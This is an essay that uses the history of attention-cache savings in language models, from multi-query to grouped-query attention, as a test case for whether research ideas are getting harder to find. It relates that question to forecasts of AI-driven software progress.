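# Are savings in the attention cache of language models running out? A test from multi-query to sparse attention

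## What the KV cache is and why it is used to test for fishing out

The KV (key-value) cache is the data a large language model keeps about the text it has already processed. The model generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally reads the whole cache for each new token. With long documents, the cache can become larger than the model itself, and reading it can take up most of the time needed to produce an answer. Since 2019, researchers have published a series of designs that shrink the cache or let the model read less of it.

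That series bears on the economic question of whether research in a field gets harder as the field advances because earlier researchers took the easy ideas. Some economists call this "fishing out". The KV cache is a small and unusually well-documented case for testing it.

### Attention

Most current language models descend from the Transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A Transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other tokens, and then a small neural network processes each token's vector separately.

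The attention step works with three further vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The layer computes them by multiplying the token's vector by three learned matrices. It then takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token up to and including that one, which gives a score for each. It divides the scores by the square root of the vectors' dimension d (how many numbers each vector has) and applies a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values:

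output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, where the weights w are the softmax of the scores q·kᵢ/√d

Suppose there are three tokens so far and their weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The keys determine these weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the tokens' values, so 70% of it comes from the first token's value.

A layer runs several such computations in parallel, called attention heads. In the original design, every head has its own matrices and so its own queries, keys and values. One head can put most of its weight on the previous word while another puts it on a name from three pages earlier. A single head would have to average the two patterns. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per attention layer, with 64 numbers in each query, key and value. Large models now have dozens of layers, each with dozens of heads.

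A model that generates text lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a mask that sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. Later tokens therefore cannot change a token's keys and values, so the model can compute them once and store them in a cache. It does not need to keep the queries, because it uses each of them only once.

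### Why decoding waits for memory

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill it processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decoding it generates the answer one token at a time. In each layer it computes the new token's query, key and value, appends the key and value to the cache, scores the query against every stored key, and adds up the stored values, weighted by those scores. After the last layer it picks the next token, and only then can it start on the one after. Training avoids this dependence because the full text is known in advance, so all positions can run at once. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, identified the dependence as the obstacle to doing the same during generation.

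The cache sits in the main memory of the accelerator (the chip that runs the model), and a long cache is far too large to keep next to the units that do the arithmetic. The chip therefore has to read it from main memory again at every step. Ordinary attention reads the whole cache, because any stored key might match the new query and checking a key requires computing its score.

How slow this is depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it loads. Singh (2026) calculates it for decoding in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*. With s tokens in the cache, one head performs 4sd operations for a new token and reads 2sd numbers. At two bytes (16 bits) per number, that is one operation per byte. Nvidia's H100 accelerator can perform about 990 trillion operations per second and load 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it needs about 295 operations per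 byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. The units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time during this part of decoding, and doubling their speed would not make it faster.

The usual way to keep a chip's arithmetic units from sitting idle is batching, in which the chip serves many requests together. The chip then loads the model's weights (its learned parameters) once for the whole batch, but it must still load a separate cache for every request. In Shazeer's analysis, for a sequence of n tokens, a model whose token vectors have D numbers and a batch of b requests, the number of memory accesses per operation grows in proportion to n/D + 1/b. A larger batch shrinks only the second term. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that memory bandwidth limits attention during decoding on present-day hardware, whatever the batch size.

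Prefill and training differ because all the tokens are available from the start, so the chip can load a key once and score it against many queries. By Singh's figures, a short prompt gives roughly one operation per byte for each token in it, so a prompt of about 300 tokens is enough to keep an H100 busy. Long prompts still take a lot of arithmetic because every token needs a score against every earlier one, and the number of scores grows with the square of the length.

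The gap was large even on short texts. Shazeer timed a translation model on one of Google's TPU chips with sequences of 128 tokens. The half of the model that reads the source sentence took 1.7 microseconds per token, and the half that writes the translation took 46. The writing half does somewhat more work per token because it also attends to the source, but far less than 27 times as much. Training took 13.2 microseconds for one source token and one target token together, less than a third of the time the model needed to write one token.

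### How large the cache gets

The size of the cache follows from a few settings of the model:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. "Key-value heads" means the number of separate sets of keys and values in a layer, which equals the number of attention heads in the original design.

In a model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit precision, each head stores a key and a value for every token. Each takes up 128 × 2 = 256 bytes, so the pair takes up 512. That makes 32,768 bytes per layer for 64 heads, and 2,621,440 bytes, or about 2.6 MB, per token for all 80 layers. A context of 131,072 tokens then needs about 344 GB. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give 40 to 192 GB as the range of memory on one accelerator.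 An H100 has 80 GB, so the cache for this single request would fill more than four of them, not counting the memory needed for the model's weights.

The example has the dimensions of Meta's Llama-3-70B, except for the number of key-value heads. Llama-3-70B has 8 per layer instead of 64, so it stores 327,680 bytes per token, or about 43 GB for the same context. The example therefore serves as a baseline, showing how much memory a model of this shape would need with the original 2017 design. The older Llama-2-13B did use that design and stores 0.82 MB per token, according to Singh's table. That is two and a half times as much as Llama-3-70B, which has more than five times as many parameters.

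### Four measures of cost

A claim that some design "cuts the cost of the cache by a factor of ten" can mean at least four things.

| Measure | What it counts | Baseline example at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stored size | Bytes of cache kept per token of context | 2.6 MB per token, 344 GB in all |
| Reads per step | Bytes of cache loaded to generate one token | 344 GB |
| Arithmetic | Operations that attention needs in one decoding step | About 344 billion |
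| Measured speed | Time per token on a particular machine | Only an experiment can give it |

The size of the stored cache limits how long a context can be and how many users a machine can serve at once. For a model like Llama-3-70B, Li and colleagues calculate that a hundred simultaneous requests of 32,768 tokens each need about a terabyte. The amount of cache read at each step limits decoding speed, and the total read grows faster than the cache itself. With a prompt of S tokens and an answer of T tokens, the model reads TS + T(T−1)/2 cached positions in total. For a prompt of 131,072 tokens and an answer of 32,768, Li and colleagues calculate that this comes to about 1.6 million gigabytes. An H100 running at its full bandwidth would need about eight minutes for these reads alone.

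In ordinary attention, the model reads everything it stores at each step, so stored size and reads per step rise and fall together. In later designs where several heads share one set of keys and values, stored size and reads both fall, but the amount of arithmetic stays the same because each head still computes its own scores. If the model instead skips most of the earlier tokens at each step, reads and arithmetic fall, but stored size need not fall, because a token skipped at one step may matter at the next.

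One saving can also reduce another. *Native Sparse Attention* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes this for Quest, a method in which each head picks its own subset of the cache to read. When each head has its own keys and values, Quest saves both arithmetic and reads. When a group of heads shares them, the chip has to load every token that any head in the group has picked, and much of the saving in reads disappears.

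Measured speed is what users notice, but it is the hardest measure to compare between papers. The chip has to load the weights as well as the cache, and for Llama-3-70B the weights come to 140 GB. For a single request at 131,072 tokens, cutting the cache in the baseline example to an eighth reduces the total loaded per step from 484 GB to 183 GB, so decoding can speed up by a factor of about 2.6 at most. At 4,000 tokens the same cut would make almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues cite theoretical estimates that attention takes up 70 to 80% of the time per token at a context of 64,000 tokens. If that is right, eliminating attention time entirely would make the whole model between 3.3 and 5 times faster. A series that switches between stored size and speed partway through can therefore make progress appear to speed up or stall when it has done neither.

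### Fishing out

The phrase "fishing out" compares a field of research to a pond. People catch the easiest fish first, and each later catch takes longer. The claim is that each new research gain likewise takes more effort than the last, in people, experiments and computation.

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen for crop yields, for medicine, and in more than 85% of the US firms in their sample. Falling productivity does not prove fishing out, because it could also come from larger teams duplicating each other's work. Klüppel and Knott (2022), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested for fishing out directly by checking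 whether firms produce less new knowledge when more already exists, and found the opposite for US firms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether this kind of slowdown has begun in AI research.

If the number of researchers in a whole economy rises while growth stays flat, ideas may be getting harder to find, or the researchers may have spread over a growing number of products. Bloom and colleagues preferred narrow cases because a single product with a good measure of progress removes most of that ambiguity, and the same reason applies to the KV cache.

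The KV cache looks like such a case. The goal has hardly changed, which is to handle long contexts with less memory and computation without making the model worse. The papers are dated, list their authors and report numbers, and a reader can check the numbers for stored size by hand with the formula above. The steps are multi-query attention in 2019, in which all heads of a layer share one set of keys and values; grouped-query attention in 2023, in which groups of heads share a set; multi-head latent attention in 2024, which stores one compressed vector per token; and trainable sparse attention in 2025, in which the model learns which earlier tokens to skip.

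A narrow case may not be representative, as Bloom and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. Returns might fall within every line of research while people keep opening new ones. It is also debatable whether skipping tokens belongs to the same line of research as sharing keys or starts a new one.

The answer matters to forecasts of what happens when AI systems take over improving AI software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, weigh two opposing effects, with better AI speeding up research while the remaining improvements get harder to find. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat runaway progress as possible only if the first effect outpaces the second. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the feedback from AI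 improving AI is still too weak for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though it appears to be strengthening. How much stronger it must get depends partly on how fast the returns to research diminish.

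## Stating the test so that it can fail

Economists developed a way to describe diminishing returns to research while trying to explain economic growth. In growth models from around 1990, a fixed number of researchers produced a fixed growth rate, so adding researchers should have raised it. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that rich countries had multiplied their researchers since the middle of the twentieth century without growing any faster. He proposed a model in which the pace of progress also depends on how much people have already discovered.

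Samuel Kortum's 1997 model suggests why past discoveries might make new ones harder. Research in the model is like drawing numbers at random from an urn and keeping only the highest. After ten draws, the next has one chance in 11 of setting a record, and after a thousand, one in 1,001. How far the record rises depends on the distribution of numbers in the urn. If they follow a Pareto distribution, in which very large numbers are rare but always possible, every doubling of the total number of draws multiplies the typical record by the same factor. If the numbers have a maximum, the record gradually approaches it and progress ends. The early draws may look much the same in both cases.

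### The idea production function

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write Jones's equation as

(dA/dt) / A = θ × I^λ / A^β

A is efficiency. For the KV cache it could be the number of tokens of context that fit in a gigabyte. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, so the left side is proportional growth, such as 40% a year. I is research effort, for example the number of researchers at work. The remaining symbols are constants:

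- θ (theta) sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. Below 1, people partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how much past progress slows the next proportional gain. At β = 0 it has no effect. At β = 0.5, a team that has made its technology four times as efficient improves it at half the rate it did at the start.

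Bloom and colleagues use a simpler relation, in which research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimate that number by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. Chip density kept doubling at a steady rate while the effective number of researchers rose more than 18-fold, so research productivity in chips fell by the same factor. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, research productivity equals θ/A^β, which falls as A rises if β is above zero.

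λ and β are hard to estimate separately, because effort and efficiency usually rise together. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is easier. If A grows at a steady rate, the right side of the equation must stay constant, so I^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. That means λ times the growth rate of effort (g_I) equals β times the growth rate of efficiency (g_A), and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

Over a long period of steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as current effort. So r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once.

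### Why the value 1 matters

With human researchers, r = 1 is not a threshold. If their number keeps growing exponentially, efficiency eventually does too, whatever the value of r. If their number stays fixed, any β above zero slows progress.

That changes when the technology supplies the effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a plain-language companion to Erdil and colleagues' paper, considers the extreme case in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. Effort is then I = cA, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research the same computers can do. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives a growth rate of θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β, meaning r is above 1.

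If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r = 2 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, any number of doublings will take no more than about 3.4 years in total, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite at that point. If β is 2 instead, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Research productivity falls in both cases, but at r = 2 the extra AI effort more than makes up for it.

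Real research also needs experiments, and better software may not make them much cheaper. Epoch AI warns that if so, the simple model overstates the case for runaway progress. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for the computing power used in experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues judge the findings inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues replace the one-for-one link between efficiency and effort with two links, one from efficiency to AI capability and one from capability to research effort. They have an estimate for the first but almost no evidence on the second, so they calculate how strong the second would have to be for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points. If r is 1, each extra point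 would then have to raise research effort by more than 15%. Their rough figure for recent years is 9%, which is probably too high because it relies on engineers' own reports of a fourfold gain. If r is 2, however, the threshold falls to just under 8%, which the 9% figure would exceed.

### Published estimates of r

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day, and efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gains. With 255 observations, they could fit a version of Jones's equation that allows for random jumps, and they estimated r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.

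For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress over several years, which amounts to a single observation. They measured effort by the number of distinct authors publishing on the subject. They started with a deliberately vague assumption, that r had a 90% chance of being between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it on that one observation.

| Field | r (uncertainty) | r from dividing growth rates |
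|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2013–2024 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 2.4 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.44 (90% interval 0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| Solvers for logic problems (SAT), 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |
| Whole US economy, 1948–2014 | 0.25 (standard error 0.06, assuming λ > 0) | 0.27 |
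| Frontier AI (Cunningham and colleagues) | – | About 1 |

SAT solvers are the only entry whose whole interval lies above 1, but the rate of progress used for that estimate has weak support. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling for chips. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result, which is below 1 but not far enough below to rule out values above 1.

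The figure for frontier AI is a rough estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, which includes both staff and computing power, each triple every year. They also list other estimates of frontier progress, from 2.5 to 10 times a year, which would put r between 0.8 and 2.1 if effort still tripled. Effort may also be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

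With the US economy data, Erdil and colleagues could not reject that λ is zero, which would mean the measured effort had no effect on progress. Effort and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. The chess data do show an effect of effort (p = 0.004), though developers may also have run more tests when progress looked promising.

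Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models, and the spread in the table supports this. Experts disagree less about whether β is above zero. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both Erdil's group and Eth and Davidson find that software progress does not accelerate unless AI feeds back into the research.

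### Why gains must be compared as ratios

Suppose one design cuts the cache for a request from 100 GB to 10 GB, and a later one cuts it from 10 GB to 1 GB. The earlier design saved 90 GB and the later one 9 GB, so the gain in bytes fell to a tenth. But the number of requests that fit into 100 GB of memory rose from 1 to 10 and then to 100. The earlier design made room for 9 more requests and the later one for 90, so the gain in requests grew tenfold. Only the ratio is the same by both measures. Each design improved efficiency by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings.

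Some measures are already on a doubling scale and need converting first. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues counted about 99 points of Elo, the usual chess rating, as one doubling of computing time. By that rule, a program that gains 99 points every year improves by a steady factor of two, although each gain is a smaller percentage of its rating than the last.

In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a blog comment on Bloom and colleagues' paper, the writer wondered why proportional growth should be the benchmark for "harder". That is a fair question for living standards, but the benchmark is less arbitrary for AI research because the argument about acceleration depends on whether doubling effort at least doubles efficiency.

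Whether a study finds fishing out can depend on its benchmark. Multiplying Jones's equation by A shows that absolute progress, dA/dt, is proportional to A^(1−β). If β is between 0 and 1, a team of constant size makes larger absolute improvements over time but smaller proportional ones. So Klüppel and Knott could be right that firms produce more new knowledge when more already exists, even if research productivity, as Bloom defines it, is falling.

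Ratios also have a weakness, since a tenfold saving on a small part of the cost is worth little. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes whose costs add up. Total cost cannot fall below the cost of one process, however efficient the other becomes. A high r for the KV cache would therefore be evidence about cache research, but AI systems as a whole could still improve much more slowly.

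### Three meanings of "running out"

People who say that savings are running out may mean that each new design saves less than the last. Suppose three designs improve efficiency by factors of eight, four and two, or three doublings, two and one. If they took three, two and one years of work, each year produced one doubling and research productivity stayed constant. Shrinking improvements are therefore not evidence of fishing out unless we also know how much work each one took. The size of each improvement also depends partly on how teams publish, since a team can put two ideas into one paper or split them across two.

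Others mean that the savings hold up but take more effort to find. Suppose every design quadruples efficiency, and the effort per design runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Each unit of effort then yields two doublings of efficiency at first and an eighth of a doubling at the end, so research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has fallen by a factor of 16. But total effort runs 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, so it soon roughly doubles with each design while efficiency doubles twice. r therefore approaches 2, well inside the range where AI-supplied effort could speed up progress. If effort per design rose 16-fold each time instead, r would approach 0.5. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the two cases lead to opposite forecasts for automated research.

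Finally, savings could stop because the technology is near a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already runs at 50% of the maximum efficiency, so nobody can speed it up by more than a factor of two. Returns can stay high until shortly before the limit, so a value of r calculated from past progress gives little warning, and evidence for a limit has to come from the technology itself.

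### The procedure

1. Fix the measure. Use stored size, in bytes per token of context, for a model of fixed dimensions. Where a design mainly reduces reads per step, compute a separate series for reads from the first design to the last, and never join the two.
2. Hold quality constant. Compare models of similar size and training that score about equally well. If a design makes the model worse, count only the saving it achieves without that loss.
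3. Date each step by the first public description that includes results from a trained language model. Adoption can come years later and depends on other things.
4. Count the effort behind each step, including people, experiments, computing power and, as far as possible, failed attempts. Give a low and a high estimate, and settle both before looking at the savings.
5. Compute the returns. Take doublings of efficiency per unit of effort for each step, then divide total doublings of efficiency by total doublings of cumulative effort to get r.
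6. Check selection and limits. Ask which failed designs are missing from the list, and how much further the measure could fall in principle.

The original design and its four successors give five values of A, with four intervals between them. By Erdil and colleagues' count, fitting Jones's equation with a simple noise term requires four intervals, so no data would be left to check whether the equation fits. The series can therefore support little more than dividing growth rates.

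### What would count as an answer

| Result at equal quality | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Doublings per unit of effort fall from the earlier designs to the later ones, on both the low and the high count of effort | Supports fishing out |
| They hold steady or rise on both counts | Counts against fishing out |
| The direction depends on the count, or differs between stored size and reads | Decides nothing |

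Whether r is above 1 is a separate question and needs a wide margin. Dividing growth rates gave a higher r than the fuller method in all six of Erdil and colleagues' cases, and almost three times as high for chess. An estimate from the cache series should therefore count as above 1 only if it exceeds 3 even with the fastest plausible growth in effort. It should count as below 1 only if it stays below 1 even with the slowest plausible growth in effort. Any other result leaves the question open.

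Neither a smaller saving in bytes, for the reasons above, nor a year or two without a new design should count for or against the claim that savings are running out. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, so a study that ended in 2019 would have missed the largest gain in the series.

Even a clear fall in productivity could come from duplicated work, because five values are too few to separate β from λ. Team size is a partial check. If a small group late in the series still finds a large saving with little effort, duplication is the better explanation for the fall.

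## Sharing keys and values between heads: multi-query and grouped-query attention

In the original design, a model with 64 attention heads per layer stores 64 keys and 64 values for every token in every layer. Multi-query attention (MQA), which Shazeer proposed in November 2019, stores one key and one value instead. All heads in the layer share them, but each head still has its own query.

### How multi-query attention works

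For each new token, an MQA layer does the following:

1. It multiplies the token's vector by a different query matrix for each head, which gives as many queries as there are heads.
2. It multiplies the same vector by a single key matrix and a single value matrix, and adds the resulting key and value to the cache.
3. Each head computes its attention in the usual way, with its own query and the shared keys and values. It multiplies the result by its own output matrix, and the layer adds up the results of all the heads.

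Each head has its own query, so the heads can still attend to different tokens, but they now share one key and one value for each earlier token. With separate key matrices, one head's key for a word might reflect the word's grammatical role and another's its topic. Under MQA, a single key has to carry both kinds of information.

The saving lowers Shazeer's ratio of memory accesses to arithmetic operations. With n tokens in the sequence, D numbers in a token's vector and b requests in the batch, the original design makes bn²D memory accesses for the cache and nD² for the weights, and performs bnD² operations. Its ratio is therefore n/D + 1/b.

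The number of operations is the same under MQA. But with h heads, MQA keeps only one head's keys and values out of h, so the cache term shrinks to bn²D/h. A term bnD for the new tokens' own vectors, which was too small to matter next to the full cache, now appears as well. The ratio becomes

1/D + n/(Dh) + 1/b

In the earlier baseline example, with 64 heads and token vectors of 8,192 numbers, MQA lowers the ratio from about 1.02 to about 0.03 if the chip serves 64 requests of 8,192 tokens each. These formulas leave out constant factors, so only the comparison between the two values is meaningful. About half of the remaining ratio comes from loading the weights, which MQA does little to reduce.

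### The translation experiment

Shazeer tested the idea on English-German translation against a baseline model with eight heads per layer and 211 million parameters. MQA removes most of the key and value matrices, so he widened the small neural network in each layer to bring the MQA model back up to 211 million parameters.

The decoder (the half of the model that writes the translation) became 12 times faster, going from 46 microseconds per token to 3.8. The cache shrank only to an eighth of its size, so fewer reads cannot explain the whole gain. Shazeer gives no reason for the rest, but the chip's matrix hardware may work more efficiently when it multiplies eight queries by the same keys at once. Training time barely changed.

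Shazeer measured quality with perplexity and BLEU. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Its logarithm rose from 1.424 for the baseline to 1.439 with MQA, an increase of about 1.5% in perplexity itself. BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with human translations. It fell from 26.7 to 26.5 on the development set, the data researchers use to compare versions of a model. On the separate test set, the MQA model scored 28.5 and the baseline 28.4 when both kept four candidate translations at each step. Shazeer lists one result per design, so differences this small could be chance.

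A more obvious way to shrink the cache is to use fewer or smaller heads. Shazeer trained four such models, all with the same cache size and number of parameters as the MQA model. He then repeated the comparison with language models of 192 million parameters.

| Design | Relative cache size | Log-perplexity, translation | BLEU, development set | Perplexity, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads of 128 numbers (baseline) | 1 | 1.424 | 26.7 | 29.9 |
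| Multi-query, 8 heads of 128 | 1/8 | 1.439 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| 1 head of 128 | 1/8 | 1.518 | 25.8 | 31.2 |
| 2 heads of 64 | 1/8 | 1.480 | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| 4 heads of 32 | 1/8 | 1.488 | 26.1 | 31.0 |
| 8 heads of 16 | 1/8 | 1.513 | 25.8 | 30.9 |

The best of the four alternatives lost more than three times as much quality as MQA on both tasks. This is the main evidence that MQA was an advance, because anyone could already have made the cache eight times smaller in 2019, but only by accepting a noticeably worse model.

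Shazeer also tried limiting the decoder's attention within its own output to the current token and the 31 before it. That halved the original model's decoding time, from 46 microseconds to 23, but it took only 13% off the MQA model's, from 3.8 to 3.3. If researchers had adopted this limit first, it would have looked like a twofold gain and MQA like a sevenfold one. The measured speedup from each change therefore depends on which changes came before it.

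Two later comparisons on computer code gave different results. DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) compared a model of about a billion parameters that used MQA with another that used ordinary attention. The MQA model generated programs almost 13 times as fast and solved 17.3% of the problems, against 17.0% for the other. In *SantaCoder* (2023), ordinary attention did as well as MQA or slightly better in every matched comparison. The largest gap was on one set of Python problems, where the MQA model solved 27% at the first attempt and the ordinary model solved 31%.

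### A saving that depends on how the chips divide the work

Large models do not fit on one chip, so operators split them across several, usually by giving each chip some of the heads. In the original design, each chip then stores only the keys and values of its own heads. Under MQA, every head needs the same keys and values, so every chip must keep a copy, and the saving disappears.

In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) solved this by splitting the cache across chips by request, so that each chip stores the complete cache for some of the requests. The chips exchange the new tokens' queries, keys and values at every step. This moves little data, because it involves only one token per request, while the cache may hold thousands for each request.

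They tested the method on 64 chips with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that uses MQA. For comparison, they built a version with ordinary attention and halved the width of its heads to keep the number of parameters in the attention layers the same. They then calculated the longest context that would fit if the cache could take up 30% of the memory.

| Design | Longest context, 128 requests | Longest context, 512 requests |
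|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1,320 tokens | 330 tokens |
| MQA, divided by head | 660 tokens | 165 tokens |
| MQA, divided by request | 43,000 tokens | 10,700 tokens |

When the cache was divided among chips by head, MQA did half as well as ordinary attention, because each chip stored one head either way and the MQA head was twice as wide. When it was divided by request, MQA did about 32 times better than ordinary attention, which matches the cache formula for 64 heads of 128 numbers against one head of 256. (PaLM has 48 heads, but Pope and colleagues padded them to 64 so that they would divide evenly.) Three years after Shazeer's paper, obtaining that saving on a large machine still took careful engineering.

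### Grouped-query attention

MQA could make a model worse, and anyone with a trained model had to train another to use it. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems.

Grouped-query attention (GQA) divides the heads of a layer into groups, and the heads in each group share one set of keys and values. GQA with eight groups is called GQA-8. In a layer with 64 heads, this means eight heads share each set, and the cache is an eighth of its original size. GQA with one group is the same as MQA, and GQA with as many groups as heads is the same as the original design.

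To convert a trained model, Ainslie and colleagues average the key matrices of all the heads in a group into one, and do the same with the value matrices. They then train the model for another 5% of the original number of steps so that it can adapt, which they call uptraining. Averaging worked better than keeping only one head's matrices, and both worked better than starting from random numbers. A model converted to GQA performed reasonably even before uptraining, while one converted to MQA needed some uptraining to be useful. Increasing uptraining from 5% to 10% of the original steps brought little further gain.

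The main experiment used the Large and XXL sizes of T5, a family of Google text models. The scores are averages over five summarisation tests, one translation test and one question-answering test.

| Model | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, ordinary attention | 0.37 | 46.0 |
| T5-XXL, ordinary attention | 1.51 | 47.2 |
| T5-XXL, MQA | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5-XXL, GQA-8 | 0.28 | 47.1 |

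MQA made the XXL model more than six times as fast but lowered its score by 0.6 points, half the difference between T5-Large and T5-XXL. The MQA model was still faster than T5-Large and scored higher, so for many users it would have been a good trade. GQA-8 recovered 0.5 of the 0.6 points and was still more than five times as fast as the original. Its cache is eight times as large as MQA's, but each sample took only 17% longer because the cache is only part of what the chip has to load and process.

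Ainslie and colleagues acknowledge that Rouge, the standard score for summaries, is flawed, and that they cannot be certain they have the trade-off right. They also did not train an XXL model with GQA from scratch, so they could not tell how much of the remaining loss came from the conversion.

The averages also hide a problem that Ainslie and colleagues describe in an appendix. They trained several T5-Large models from scratch with MQA, and all of them had frequent loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error. When these models were fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs, training diverged immediately, meaning the error grew instead of shrinking. Uptrained MQA models were more stable, but their results on some tasks varied so much that the researchers reported the average of three runs. Uptrained GQA models seemed stable, and the researchers did not investigate the cause of the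 MQA instability further. The problem cannot be universal, since Google trained PaLM with MQA, but benchmark scores do not reflect the risk of ruining an expensive training run.

### Quality in later comparisons

Other teams have since compared all three designs in models trained from scratch. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model with each design, adjusting the other layers to keep the total sizes similar. GQA with eight sets of keys and values did about as well as ordinary attention on most tests, and better than MQA on average. The differences were small. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, the best and worst designs were less than one percentage point apart.

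*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports a similar comparison. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 1.7 points lower on a set of standard tasks with MQA than with ordinary attention, but no lower with eight sets of keys and values. On plain text prediction, however, both shared designs were worse than ordinary attention by more than the paper's threshold for a very likely degradation, and eight sets closed only a third of the gap between MQA and ordinary attention. The Falcon team had not enlarged the other layers to make up for the missing matrices, so some of the decline may be due to the models being smaller.

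*Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) reports results more favourable to sharing. On the kind of web text used for training, models with four sets of keys and values had lower perplexity than models with ordinary attention at all four sizes, from 183 million to 1.47 billion parameters. Averaged over five collections of text, their perplexity was lower at the two larger sizes but higher at the two smaller ones. MQA did worse than ordinary attention at 183 and 433 million parameters and better at 876 million.

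| Comparison | Measure | Ordinary | GQA | MQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and colleagues, T5-XXL | Average score, higher is better | 47.2 | 47.1 | 46.6 |
| *Llama 2*, 30 billion parameters | HellaSwag, higher is better | 75.1 | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, 3 billion | Standard tasks, higher is better | 54.4 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, 876 million | Perplexity on web text, lower is better | 11.50 | 11.34 | 11.41 |

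GQA is within 0.2 points of ordinary attention or ahead of it in every row, so it seems fair to treat the two as equal in quality, at least for models of these sizes. MQA is behind in three of the four, usually by a little. I would not rely much on the exact size of that gap, because these teams used different tests and mostly trained one model per design.

### Was GQA a step backwards?

GQA complicates the test because it came later than MQA but stores more. In the baseline example, the original design needs 2.6 MB of cache per token, MQA needs 41 KB and GQA-8 needs 328 KB. Measured by cache size alone, MQA improved efficiency by six doublings in 2019, and GQA-8 reversed three of them in 2023. That measure would show research regressing just as developers of large models were adopting its results.

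The rule on holding quality constant was meant for such cases, but it does not settle this one. If MQA's loss of quality disqualifies it, MQA is credited with no doublings and GQA with three. If the loss is small enough to ignore, MQA is credited with six and GQA with minus three. Productivity rises sharply in the first case and collapses in the second, and the choice between them depends on a difference of half a point in the average score on seven tests. The answer could also lie in between, because the Falcon team suspected that enlarging their MQA model slightly would close the gap. MQA would then be credited with most of its six doublings, minus an allowance for the extra parameters.

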